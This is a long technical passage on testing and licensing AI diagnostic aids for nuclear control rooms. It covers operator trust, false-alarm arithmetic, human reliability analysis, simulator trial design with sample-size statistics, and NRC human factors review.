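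One meta-analysis that Yamani and colleagues cite found that people trusted AI more if it performed well and reliably, but that its apparent personality, human-likeness and reputation also predicted trust. A language model with a friendly manner may therefore gain more trust than its accuracy justifies. In some studies people relied more on automation when the stakes were high, but in others they used it less.

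Trust also differs from reliance. An operator may distrust an aid and still follow it because she has no time to check, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace counting how much wrong advice operators accept in trials.

### A trial with a power grid operator

Researchers have studied rejected advice less than accepted advice. One detailed example comes from the electricity grid, not nuclear power. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend how to keep the grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. In the pilot, one participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, both with ACAT and with only the written procedures.

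In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure. His average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he often did not use it.

His reasons for refusing ACAT's recommendations were mostly practical. ACAT identified locations by number, while operators know them by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort. He solved every scenario without doing so. Some of his refusals were therefore probably right. The recommendations needed to improve, so better explanations alone would not have solved the problem.

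One scenario came closer to a case of undervalued advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues scored each solution by how much it changed the grid (lower is better). After a transformer failure, the participant scored 369 without ACAT and 182 with it, but he took almost twice as long with ACAT and trusted it less. They conclude that ACAT objectively helped him. However, he had already solved the scenario once before he used ACAT on it, and he scored 285 when he repeated it without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

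The study shows that an expert may ignore an aid for reasons that an accuracy test wouldn't reveal. It had one participant, so it can't show how often operators reject correct advice.

### Rare events and false alarms

Operators can also have good reason to doubt a very accurate detector if the fault it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of tube ruptures and raises a false alarm in 1% of other abnormal events. If one abnormal event in 1,000 is a rupture, 100,000 abnormal events would produce these results:

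| | Rupture alarm | No rupture alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Another event | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct, even though the developer could truthfully advertise 99% detection. An operator who dismissed every alarm would usually be right but would also dismiss the real rupture.

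The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is almost always correct, mostly because ruptures are rare. A label that always read "no rupture" would be right in 99.9% of these events but would give operators no useful information.

The result depends heavily on when the crew uses the detector. Suppose the crew consults it only after a reactor trip with falling coolant pressure, and one in ten of these events is a rupture. About 92% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. A team should therefore calculate the share of correct alarms for the situation in which operators will see them.

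Independent evidence has a similar effect. Suppose a radiation monitor reads high in 95% of ruptures and 1% of other events, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. If both indicate a rupture, the chance of one in the original example rises from 9% to about 90%. If the detector already uses that monitor, their agreement raises the chance much less.

### When the aid reduces error and when it adds to it

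The share of correct alarms doesn't show what the crew will do with them. A simple model adds the crew's response, using illustrative figures for the choice of which steam generator to close off:

- Without the aid, the crew makes the wrong choice in 2% of ruptures.
- The aid gives wrong advice in 5% of ruptures.
- When the advice is right, the crew still makes the wrong choice 0.2% of the time.
- When the advice is wrong, the crew accepts a share *a* of it. If the crew rejects it, the error rate is the same 2% as without the aid.

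The total error rate is then

$$E = 0.95\times0.002 + 0.05\,[\,a+(1-a)\times0.02\,]$$

The first term covers right advice and the second covers wrong advice. If the crew accepts 30% of the wrong advice, total error is about 1.8%, slightly lower than without the aid. If the crew accepts 50%, total error rises to about 2.7%. The break-even point is near 35%, so whether the software makes a crew safer depends on how often that crew accepts wrong advice.

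A more accurate aid can lead to more total error. Suppose a second aid is wrong in only 3% of ruptures, but the crew accepts 80% of its mistakes because they trust its good record. Total error would be about 2.6%, compared with 1.8% for the first aid at 30% acceptance.

Accuracy still matters a great deal. If the aid were wrong in 1% of ruptures, total error would be about 1.2% even if the crew accepted every mistake. But to show with 95% confidence that an aid is wrong no more than 1% of the time, a team would need about 300 independent, realistic test cases with no errors.

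In the model, rejecting correct recommendations also increases total error. The 0.2% figure would result if the crew rejected one correct recommendation in ten and then made the wrong choice at the unaided rate. If the crew rejected half of the correct recommendations and still accepted 30% of the wrong ones, total error would rise to about 2.5%. A warning that made operators more sceptical of all the aid's advice could therefore increase error.

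Nuclear crews may have less to gain from AI advice than the clinicians in Stein's example, where the advice would have to be biased in roughly 20% to 28% of cases before the harm cancelled the benefit. A crew that already gets 98% of decisions right has little room to improve, so far fewer mistakes by an aid would cancel the benefit.

The model probably favors the aid too much because it assumes that the crew's unaided error rate is the same in every case. The cases that mislead the aid, such as small leaks or failed monitors, will often be hard for people too. If the crew's unaided error rate is 10% in those cases but still averages 2% across all ruptures, the break-even point falls to about 29%. The crew that accepts 30% of wrong advice would then do slightly better without the aid.

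### Putting the aid into a human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis is the formal method for making such estimates. Its main result is a human error probability, the estimated chance that an operator fails a defined task under stated conditions. A plant's probabilistic safety assessment combines these probabilities with those of equipment failures to estimate how likely an accident is.

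Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026) describe the usual steps of a human reliability analysis in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. Analysts first define the scenario, including the state of the plant and the people involved. They then break down the task, identify possible errors, represent those errors in a model of the accident, and estimate their probabilities.

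Analysts also consider performance shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely, such as stress, time, training and the quality of procedures. Some methods start with a basic error probability and multiply it by a value for each factor. For example, if the basic probability of a wrong diagnosis is 1% and high stress doubles it, the estimate becomes 2%.

In the error model, right advice from an AI aid multiplies the crew's 2% error probability by 0.1, while wrong advice that the crew accepts half the time multiplies it by more than 25. Treating the aid as one more favourable factor with a single multiplier would hide that difference. It would be clearer to divide the accident model into two branches, one for right advice and one for wrong advice, and estimate the crew's error probability in each.

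The branch for wrong advice has to include dependence, meaning that one failure makes another more likely. An early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between people's actions. Its formulas have the same form as the error model, so each level corresponds to a share of wrong advice accepted. The table assumes that the crew's error probability is 2% without the aid and that the aid is wrong in 5% of ruptures, as before.

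| Dependence | Wrong advice accepted | Crew error after wrong advice | Total error with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Low | 5% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 14% | 16% | 1.0% |
| High | 50% | 51% | 2.7% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 5.2% |

An analyst who chooses "moderate" dependence would conclude that the aid halves the crew's errors, while one who chooses "high" would conclude that it increases them by more than a third. THERP's dependence levels were meant for people and successive tasks, so they offer little guidance on which level fits an AI aid and a crew.

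The aid and the crew can also fail together even if the crew accepts none of the aid's advice, for example if both rely on the same failed radiation monitor. The analyst has to model that shared cause separately from automation bias, because training operators to question the aid won't correct the monitor's readings.

### Where the data run out

Blackett and colleagues reviewed published work and interviewed 21 experts in seven countries. They found that most human reliability methods date from the time of analogue control rooms. Most models for estimating error probabilities contain no data on errors in complex work with automation. Small modular reactors are compact reactors that companies plan to build largely in factories. Many designs rely heavily on automation, and the researchers expect the first analyses of these reactors to be highly uncertain.

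When data are missing, analysts turn to expert judgement, which has its own biases. An expert who starts from the familiar error estimate for a conventional control room may adjust it too little for an automated one. Experts have also disagreed about basic working conditions. Many expected operators to have long periods with too little to do, but a few thought testing and administration would keep them busy.

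High automation also changes which errors matter. Analysts have traditionally concentrated on mistakes that operators make after an accident starts. Some designers say their reactors need no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents they are designed to withstand. Blackett and colleagues point out that this only means the safety analysis doesn't depend on such actions. Operators would still have to monitor the automatic and passive systems and step in if one failed. Maintenance mistakes made before the accident could also have disabled those systems.

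An AI aid creates similar opportunities for hidden errors. A technician might leave a radiation monitor wrongly calibrated, or an engineer might install a software version trained on the wrong plant configuration. Either mistake could go unnoticed for months, until the aid misses a leak. Analysts have less guidance and experience with these errors than with operators' mistakes during an accident.

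Idaho National Laboratory found related problems when it reviewed how the NRC identifies important human actions, meaning those that matter most for safety. Which actions the NRC identifies affects how closely it examines displays, procedures and training. In *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) note that the NRC's guidance on changes to human actions uses measures such as how much the plant's risk would rise if an action always failed. The guidance rarely considers human error probabilities or performance shaping factors. It may therefore overlook critical actions that score low on these measures, such as returning a valve to its proper position after a test. Yet in a pilot of a faster review process, the same guidance gave far more conservative results than other risk assessments.

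Park and colleagues also doubt that error probabilities and multipliers from traditional plants will suit highly automated reactors. The same task may need a very low multiplier while the automation works and a very high one after it fails. Like the Swedish report, the paper covers automation in general and contains no error data for AI aids.

Records of real events can provide only some of the missing evidence. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reported events at Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. The odds that people had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the event involved an interface problem. This is a plausible warning for designers who place AI advice beside procedures, but the estimate is very uncertain. With so few events, even the split of the data that would give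 the most precise estimate produces a 95% range of about 0.85 to 6.5, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

A more basic problem is that event reports leave out the times when operators did the same task correctly. An error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, so the reports alone can't provide one. A plant could learn from them how an AI aid misled someone, but not how often that happens.

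### Rating the whole system with ST-RATE

*Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* (Khalid, Bui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method intended to rate AI despite this shortage of data. The paper defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that the system will work as expected in all the conditions in which people use it. Trustworthiness in this sense is a judgement about the system, whereas trust is an operator's attitude towards it.

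Earlier methods either compare a system's outputs with known results or score qualities such as robustness and transparency. The first approach needs data that may not exist for the intended conditions, and the second depends heavily on subjective judgement. ST-RATE has three elements:

1. Analysts decide how well the system has to perform, based on the risk to the plant.
2. They model the actions of people, the behaviour of the automation and the physical process together.
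3. They include the uncertainty in each part and calculate how confident they can be that the system meets the requirement.

Suppose the team uses the error model to check a requirement that total error be below 2%, and knows only that operators will accept between 10% and 50% of wrong advice. If every value in that range is equally likely, the team can be about 62% confident that the aid meets the requirement. This confidence level is more informative than a single error estimate of 1.8%, because it shows how much the result depends on an acceptance rate that the team has not measured.

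Khalid and colleagues present ST-RATE as a way to avoid relying too much on expert judgement, but someone still has to choose the ranges. If the upper limit for accepting wrong advice were 80% instead of 50%, confidence would fall to about 36%. Their case study in a companion paper is an AI system that monitors for fires. Using the method for a diagnostic aid would require evidence about how a crew responds to the aid's advice.

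### Estimating an operator's state as events unfold

A human reliability analysis normally gives a task a single error probability, calculated in advance. Some researchers want software to estimate operators' situation awareness continuously, so that it could warn a supervisor or shift work to automation before someone makes a mistake. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) develops a model for making these estimates and tests it with a simulated tube rupture.

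The study began with 212 reports of events at Chinese plants from 2007 to 2021. Five experts rated 11 factors in each report, including training, teamwork and stress. Experts' comparisons of the factors supplied the probabilities linking those factors to situation awareness. In a simulator, 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in small teams through a scenario of about 25 minutes. Skin sensors measured signs of stress, and eye-trackers recorded changes in pupil size as a sign of attention.

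In the event data, ratings for available time and stress were negatively correlated (r = −0.252), which Chen and colleagues interpret as evidence that time pressure causes stress. But on their scale a high stress rating means that the operator was calm, so the correlation implies that operators with more time were less calm. They also recorded a zero when a report didn't mention a factor, although the scale starts at 1 for "very poor", and treating those zeros as ratings would distort the results.

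During the simulated rupture, the estimated probability of adequate situation awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762. A supervisor could hardly base a decision on such a small change. To validate the estimates, the researchers paused the simulator and tested what participants knew. The estimates differed from the test scores by about 2%, but the scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791, so guessing 0.78 every time would have been more accurate than using the model. The paper also reports scores for four points in the scenario, although the researchers paused the simulator only twice.

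A second check compared the estimates with participants' ratings of their own awareness after the scenario. The difference was not significant (p = 0.385), and Chen and colleagues describe the two as statistically equivalent, but they had too few data to support that claim. A separate neural network predicted the self-ratings with an average error of about 14%, but such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. These checks did not examine whether a low estimate comes before an actual mistake, which would be a more useful test for a live warning.

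Physical signs of mental effort can also conflict with what people report. In the power grid study, a chest strap measured how much the participant's heartbeat varied. This variation tends to fall as mental effort rises. In the failed-transformer scenario, his heartbeat suggested that he worked harder without ACAT, while his questionnaire answers suggested the opposite. Software that relied on either measure alone could have misjudged when he needed help.

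False alarms would be a problem here too. Suppose an operator loses track of the plant during 2% of the minutes on a shift. If a monitor caught 80% of those minutes and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about 14% of its warnings would be correct. If each warning transferred work from the operator to the automation, most of these transfers would be unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues suggest giving operators and supervisors instant feedback, but they did not test how monitoring affects operators. An operator who sees her score fall may become more anxious, and the skin sensor could register that anxiety as a further decline. A supervisor may also take a task away from someone who is coping well. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission, but merely having to comply with a procedure did not protect them in the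 same way. Monitoring might help if it makes operators feel more responsible, but it might only add stress if they feel watched.

For now, such sensors are better suited to simulator research, where a wrong estimate cannot affect a plant. Before a supervisor uses the estimates on shift, a team should compare crews with and without monitoring to see whether the monitored crews make fewer mistakes and still speak up when unsure.

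## Testing the aid with operators in a simulator

Whether an aid reduces error depends heavily on how often crews accept its wrong advice. A design team can only measure this by giving crews wrong advice and watching what they do, and a simulator is the only safe place to do that. Licensed crews have little time for research, so the team should first find what faults it can in tests with other people.

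### From desk review to validation

| Stage | Who takes part | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Human factors specialists and an experienced operator | Mismatched names, missing readings, advice that comes too late for the decision | How people behave |
| Simplified simulator | Students or individual operators | Whether people can find and read the advice, and which display is quicker | Whether a crew would notice a wrong diagnosis |
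| Full-scope simulator, unfinished design | A few licensed crews | Conflicts with alarms, procedures and crew roles | A reliable failure rate |
| Integrated system validation | Licensed crews who did not help design the aid | Whether the finished design meets criteria set in advance | Rare failures, or the effect of months of use |

In a desk review, the specialists go through the tube rupture procedure step by step with pictures of the screens. At each step they check that the operator would have the information she needs, under the name the procedure uses. The review takes a few days of work and can avoid the need for a simulator session just to find a badly placed button.

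Integrated system validation comes last because it tests the finished software, displays, procedures, training and staffing together. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* refers applicants to chapter 11 of NUREG-0711, the agency's guide to reviewing human factors programmes. Crews work through realistic accidents, and the team compares the results with its criteria. The team uses some measures to decide whether the design passes and others only to help explain a failure. If the design fails, the team has to correct and retest it.

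### The facilities

US plants have full-scope training simulators, but each copies one control room exactly, and engineers can't easily rearrange it to try out new displays. They are also busy. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 survey that found an average use of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week. Researchers have therefore built their own simulators.

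The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility uses a generic pressurised water reactor simulator that runs on desktop computers. The agency bought two copies in 2012, one for its headquarters and one for a partner that could recruit many participants. The University of Central Florida became that partner. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step approach. Researchers first use non-operators to find error-prone situations and sensitive measures, then repeat the work with operators, on full-scale simulators, or both.

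Idaho National Laboratory's Rancor Microworld is simpler still. It reduces the plant to a basic model of heat, water and controls that a student can learn to run. The laboratory also has the Human Systems Simulation Laboratory, a simulator with 15 glass-top panels, which are large touchscreens that show pictures of control boards. The panels can reproduce the layout of a commercial control room, and staff can load models of several real plants. A design team could use the simulator to show an aid beside a plant's existing instruments before anyone changes the real control room. However, touching a picture of a switch is different from turning a real one. *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), in the newest volume of the NRC facility's reports, compares the two kinds of panel.

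HAMMLAB, the Halden project's laboratory in Norway, has had a full-scope research simulator since 1983. Licensed crews operate it while researchers watch from a gallery. Its displays are fully digital and may be more advanced than those in American control rooms, so results may not apply to a plant with conventional panels.

The operators' background also matters. In *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024), 13 operators in a HAMMLAB trial of overview screens answered questions about a simulated pressurised water reactor. Those from boiling water reactors took twice as long per question as the others, about ten seconds more. A team that recruits whichever licensed operators are available could mistake unfamiliarity with the plant for a fault in the aid.

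### What students can and can't stand in for

The NRC compared students with former operators on three routine tasks based on a procedure for a loss of electrical power. Participants checked that equipment was in the right state, watched a gauge for changes, or found a valve and opened or shut it. The students used simplified panels with shorter equipment names. They had to score 80% in training, and all but one did. The 18 former operators, who all worked for the NRC, used the full panels.

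Both groups then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports the averages for the students and for a third group, 30 former operators on a conventional full-scope simulator. The figure for the 18 former operators is the average of the scores that Hughes and colleagues report for the two crew roles.

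| Participants | Simulator | Average workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 71 students | Digital, simplified panels | 30.9 |
| 18 former operators | Digital, full panels | 28.8 |
| 30 former operators | Conventional, full-scope | 27.9 |

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, found no significant differences in NASA-TLX ratings or in brain and heart measurements between the students and the former operators who used the digital simulator. They concluded that trained students can serve as models of expert operators and help to identify human factors problems.

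The data don't fully support that conclusion. With groups of this size, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points either way. For comparison, the former operators rated their hardest task only 14 points above their easiest. The researchers had also simplified the students' panels to make the two groups' workloads similar, so the match partly reflects the experiment's design.

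The results for the conventional simulator are also inconsistent. The 2022 paper puts 12 of the 30 operators above 60 and another six at 38 or more. Those 18 people alone would bring the group's average to at least 31.6, but the 2023 paper gives 27.9.

More importantly for an AI aid, participants in the digital simulator didn't have to diagnose anything. The experimenters had removed the simulated physics so that every participant saw the same readings, and an action in one step had no effect on the next. Hughes and colleagues chose tasks that depend on skill and rules because students lack the knowledge for other tasks. A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis may be unable to tell that it is wrong, so a trial of the aid with students would measure inexperience instead of automation bias.

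The NRC's follow-up study was more realistic. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, compared nine crews on the digital simulator with 15 on the conventional one, and concluded that digital results apply to conventional control rooms "conditionally". The groups' average ages differed by almost ten years, which could have affected the comparison. A researcher played the supervisor in every crew to keep the sessions alike. That would not work in a test of an AI aid, because the supervisor may be the person who decides whether to follow the aid's advice.

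Idaho has made similar comparisons on simpler simulators. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, compared professional and student operators on the Rancor simulator. Yang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise*, also varied the complexity of the simulator. Varying both expertise and complexity can show whether students fall further behind professionals as the plant becomes harder to run.

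A design team can reasonably use students to compare two layouts, time how long it takes to find a reading, or check whether people overlook a button, but the team needs licensed operators to find out whether a crew will reject wrong advice from the aid.

### Choosing the measures

Task success is the clearest measure. For a tube rupture, it could mean closing off the right steam generator before it fills, which the simulator's log can confirm. Response time is harder to interpret because a delay can reflect caution rather than slowness. In the NRC study, some former operators waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its limit before reporting it, to make sure the reading was stable.

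The team should count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, and define acceptance as an action the crew takes, such as closing a valve. A crew may take the recommended action because it independently reached the same diagnosis. A matched run without the aid helps to show how often crews would have taken that action anyway. If 30% of crews close off the wrong steam generator when the aid recommends it, and 10% do so in the same scenario without the aid, the advice accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points.

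Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. They freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask each operator questions about the plant, such as which steam line has high radiation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

SAGAT freezes the simulator to ask operators questions, which interrupts the work the team wants to observe. A question about radiation may also prompt an operator to look at a monitor she had ignored, so it is safer to freeze the simulator after the crew has decided what to isolate. SAGAT also tests memory, and an operator may not remember a value she could find in two seconds. Fernandes and colleagues instead left the displays on and timed the answers. In their first study, 12 operators answered 90% of the questions correctly and took about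 nine seconds for each. This method tests a display well, but an operator who finds every reading may still misunderstand the accident.

NASA-TLX is quick and familiar, but a single overall score can hide a problem. Students who used a touchscreen reported less workload than those who used a mouse, but they missed more events and made more mistakes finding the controls. In another NRC study, students with automated procedures had a lower overall score (22 or 25, depending on the level of automation) than the 71 students without them. But at the lower level of automation, their rating for the demand of keeping track of the timing of what they saw was 66 instead of 43.

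Workload ratings given during a task aren't necessarily better. When the former operators gave their ratings aloud, the researchers found no difference between tasks, possibly because the operators could hear each other and didn't want to admit they were struggling. Private ratings would avoid this. The length of the task can also distort a comparison. The gauge-watching task had the highest workload in the questionnaires, but it took about 25 minutes, while the other tasks took less than five.

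Physiological signals don't depend on people's willingness to report a high workload. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), for example, uses light to measure blood oxygen near the front of the brain. In the former operators, fNIRS distinguished the three tasks more clearly than NASA-TLX did, with effect sizes of 0.57 and 0.35, respectively. Variation in heart rate distinguished the tasks for students but not for former operators. An NRC re-analysis found that both groups rated their workload lower than the physiological signals suggested, although the difference doesn't show which measure was right.

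A low workload signal can also mean that someone has given up. Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS, EEG, ECG and GSR to measure 30 people as they played Tetris at different speeds. Brain activation rose with workload up to a point and then fell, possibly because players were tired or had stopped trying. Heart and skin signals differed little between the easy and hard games. Tetris is very different from control-room work, but a team that sees a low signal during a difficult scenario should check whether the operator was coping or had disengaged.

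Trust questionnaires are best for explaining results. Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waited for approval with automation that acted unless the operator stopped it. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly overall, although the second kind led to faster responses in some tasks. Participants' prior trust in automation predicted how they interacted with it, so the team should ask about trust before the trial as well as afterwards.

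### A test plan for the tube rupture aid

The team compares three conditions: no aid, an aid that gives only its diagnosis, and an aid that also shows the readings for and against that diagnosis. Each crew works without the aid and with one of the two versions, so 40 crews would give 20 crews per version. The numbers and limits in this plan are illustrative.

| The aid is | What happens in the plant | What the aid displays | What the crew should do |
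|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A tube ruptures in steam generator B | "Tube rupture in B" | Check B's readings and close it off |
| Wrong | A tube ruptures in A, whose radiation monitor has failed, while a leaking feedwater valve raises B's level | "Tube rupture in B" | Notice that B's radiation is normal, find the leak in A and close A off |
| Silent | A small leak starts in A | "No fault detected" | Respond to the radiation alarm and follow the leak procedure |
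| Outside its training | A tube ruptures in B and B's safety valve sticks open | Whatever the aid really produces | Recognise both faults and follow the approved procedures |

The sequence would be:

1. Train the crews on the aid over several sessions, including its known limits, so that they have a realistic idea of how reliable it is.
2. Run matched scenarios without the aid, with the fault in a different steam generator. Half the crews do these runs first and half do them last, with a few weeks between the two parts.
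3. In the runs with the aid, give each crew right advice three times before the first wrong diagnosis. Present the silent and unfamiliar cases afterwards in random order.
4. Let the crew's own supervisor lead. Nobody in the room should hint at what the aid will do.
5. Have two people score the logs separately, without knowing which version of the aid the crew had.

Only the first wrong diagnosis counts towards the acceptance criterion. Crews that did the unaided runs first may be more suspicious of that diagnosis because they have already dealt with a failed monitor, so the team should report results separately for the two run orders.

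Before the first session, the team writes down the criteria for each version:

- With right advice, no crew closes off an intact steam generator.
- With wrong advice, no more than two of the 20 crews close off B.
- When the aid is wrong or silent, the average extra time to close off A, compared with the same crews unaided, is less than two minutes. The upper end of the 95% confidence range has to be below that limit.
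- In the unfamiliar event, no more than two crews choose the wrong procedure after consulting the aid.

The limit of two crews is based on the error model, whose stricter break-even point was acceptance of about 29% of wrong advice. With two acceptances in 20, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 28%, just below that point. With three, it is about 34%, which is above it.

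This test is strict enough that an aid would fail about a third of the time even if crews accepted its wrong advice only 10% of the time. If the team has already chosen between the two versions in earlier trials, it can test one version with all 40 crews and allow up to six acceptances of wrong advice. The same aid would then pass about 90% of the time.

Twenty crews per version are also too few to compare the explanations precisely. If two crews who see the explanation accept the wrong diagnosis, at least nine who don't see it would have to accept it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

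### How many crews are enough?

If every trial has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
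| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect result from 20 crews is therefore compatible with a failure in one of every seven ruptures. A single failure in 20 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 22%. To show a rate below 1%, the team would need 299 trials with no failures or 473 trials with one.

Repeating the test with the same crews helps less than it seems to. If 20 crews each do four similar runs, the team gets 80 results, but a crew with good habits tends to do well in all four. If the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.3, the 80 results are equivalent to about 42 independent ones (80 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The highest plausible failure rate is then about 7%, rather than the 4% that 80 independent results would give.

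Comparing total error rates directly would take too many trials. The team would need about 2,300 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that an aid halves the rate of wrong isolations from 2% to 1%. Measuring how often operators accept wrong advice is more practical because the experimenters can make the aid wrong in every run, although in the plant it might be wrong in only 5% of ruptures.

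Time is easier to measure than rare errors, but eight crews may be too few. If the extra time typically varies by four minutes from crew to crew, the uncertainty with eight crews is about 2.7 minutes, so the aid would fail the two-minute criterion even if it caused no average delay. With 20 crews, the uncertainty falls to about 1.5 minutes, and the aid passes if the average delay is less than about half a minute.

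Forty crews would be hard to recruit, since a single plant may have only five or six and the NRC study had only 15 on the conventional simulator. Plants of the same design could pool their crews if they use the same aid, displays and procedures. Otherwise the team has to accept a weaker claim. Relaxing the criteria after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

### What the team can claim, and for how long

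After 20 successful runs with correct advice, the team can report that no crew closed off an intact steam generator in these scenarios with this version of the aid, and that the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The trial tested far too little to support the claim that the aid is safe. A good result can show that the design has no gross defects under the conditions tested, and a failure can reveal a defect that the team has to fix.

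Crews also know that something will probably go wrong in a simulator session, so they may check the aid more carefully than they would at four in the morning after a year of correct advice. They could therefore accept wrong advice more often in the plant than in the trial. The trial also can't show how often the aid will be wrong in the plant, because the experimenters chose how often it was wrong in the simulator. The team has to estimate the error rate by running the software without a crew on thousands of recorded and simulated cases, then combine that rate with how crews responded in the trial.

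These results apply only to the version of the aid that the crews tested. An update can make an aid more accurate on average and also introduce new mistakes. If the old version was right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 970, the update may have corrected 40 old errors and added 20. Crews who had learned when to doubt the old version would not know to doubt the new one in those 20 cases.

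After an update, the team should run both versions on the same stored cases and examine every case where the diagnosis, confidence or explanation changed. If the only differences are small changes in confidence that no operator would see, the team can reasonably keep the earlier crew results. It should run new trials with crews if the update introduces new kinds of error, changes the display or noticeably raises the aid's confidence. A large gain in accuracy also requires new trials, because crews may check a more reliable aid less often.

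A language model needs extra care because it can describe the same diagnosis differently each time. The team should keep the model's version and settings constant, generate many answers for each scenario, and include the most misleading ones in the crew trials. An aid that keeps learning during operation would no longer be the one the crews tested, so the team should switch off learning in the control room and check every change before releasing it as a numbered version.

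## Getting approval, training operators and watching the aid in use

Before a plant can use the aid, someone outside the design team has to review the evidence, even if one numbered version has done well in a simulator. How much evidence the reviewer asks for depends mainly on how much the plant relies on its operators in an accident.

### What a US reviewer looks at

Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operating plant may change equipment or procedures without prior NRC approval if the change doesn't alter its technical specifications and doesn't, for example, raise the chance of an equipment failure more than minimally. A plant could argue that an aid that only displays advice meets these conditions, but the argument is weak if wrong advice could lead the crew to close off an intact steam generator.

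NRC staff use NUREG-0711 (revision 3, 2012) to review human factors in licence amendments and new plants. Applicants submit a plan for each human factors activity and, after finishing it, a summary of the results. The guide has 12 elements, and the questions below illustrate how a reviewer might apply them to a tube rupture aid.

| Element of NUREG-0711 | A question about the aid |
|---|---|
| Programme management | Who can halt the project over a human factors problem? |
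| Operating experience review | What went wrong with similar aids, including outside nuclear power? |
| Function analysis and allocation | Which of the crew's decisions does the aid influence? |
| Task analysis | How long does the crew have to check a diagnosis? |
| Staffing and qualifications | Does the staffing plan count on the aid to replace a person? |
| Important human actions | Could wrong advice prevent the crew from isolating the leak in time? |
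| Interface design | Can an operator tell advice from an alarm? |
| Procedure development | When should the crew consult the aid, and when ignore it? |
| Training programme development | Do crews practise with the aid wrong? |
| Verification and validation | Did independent crews meet criteria set in advance? |
| Design implementation | Is the installed version the one that the crews tested? |
| Human performance monitoring | How would the plant notice that crews had stopped checking? |

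A companion document, NUREG-0700, covers the interface. Morrow and Hughes Green say its new fourth revision includes criteria for displays, alarms and navigation in digital control rooms. An aid could meet all these criteria and still name the wrong steam generator, so meeting them can't replace the crew tests that NUREG-0711 calls for.

### Part 53 and the scaled review

New plants can also apply under 10 CFR Part 53, a licensing rule for reactors of any technology. The NRC published the final version on 30 March 2026. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains how NRC staff can fit the human factors review to each application. The agency wrote NUREG-0711 for large light-water reactors. Applying it unchanged to a small reactor could require more work than the risk justifies and still miss what is unusual about the design.

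Suppose an applicant proposes a small pressurised water reactor with a tube rupture aid. The reviewer would work through five steps:

1. **Characterisation.** The reviewer records how the plant will run, including who does what, how many staff there are, and how they handle normal operation, accidents, maintenance and tests. The record would show that an AI aid helps to diagnose tube ruptures.
2. **Targeting.** The reviewer selects features that matter because of their risk, their safety significance or the uncertainty around them. The aid would be an obvious choice, since there is almost no operating experience with anything like it.
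3. **Screening.** The reviewer chooses which of the applicant's activities to examine for each feature, such as the task analysis and the crew trials.
4. **Grading.** The reviewer picks the standards to apply. For a computerised procedure there is an industry standard, IEEE 1786. For a learned diagnostic aid, the reviewer would have to judge how far standards for conventional automation fit.
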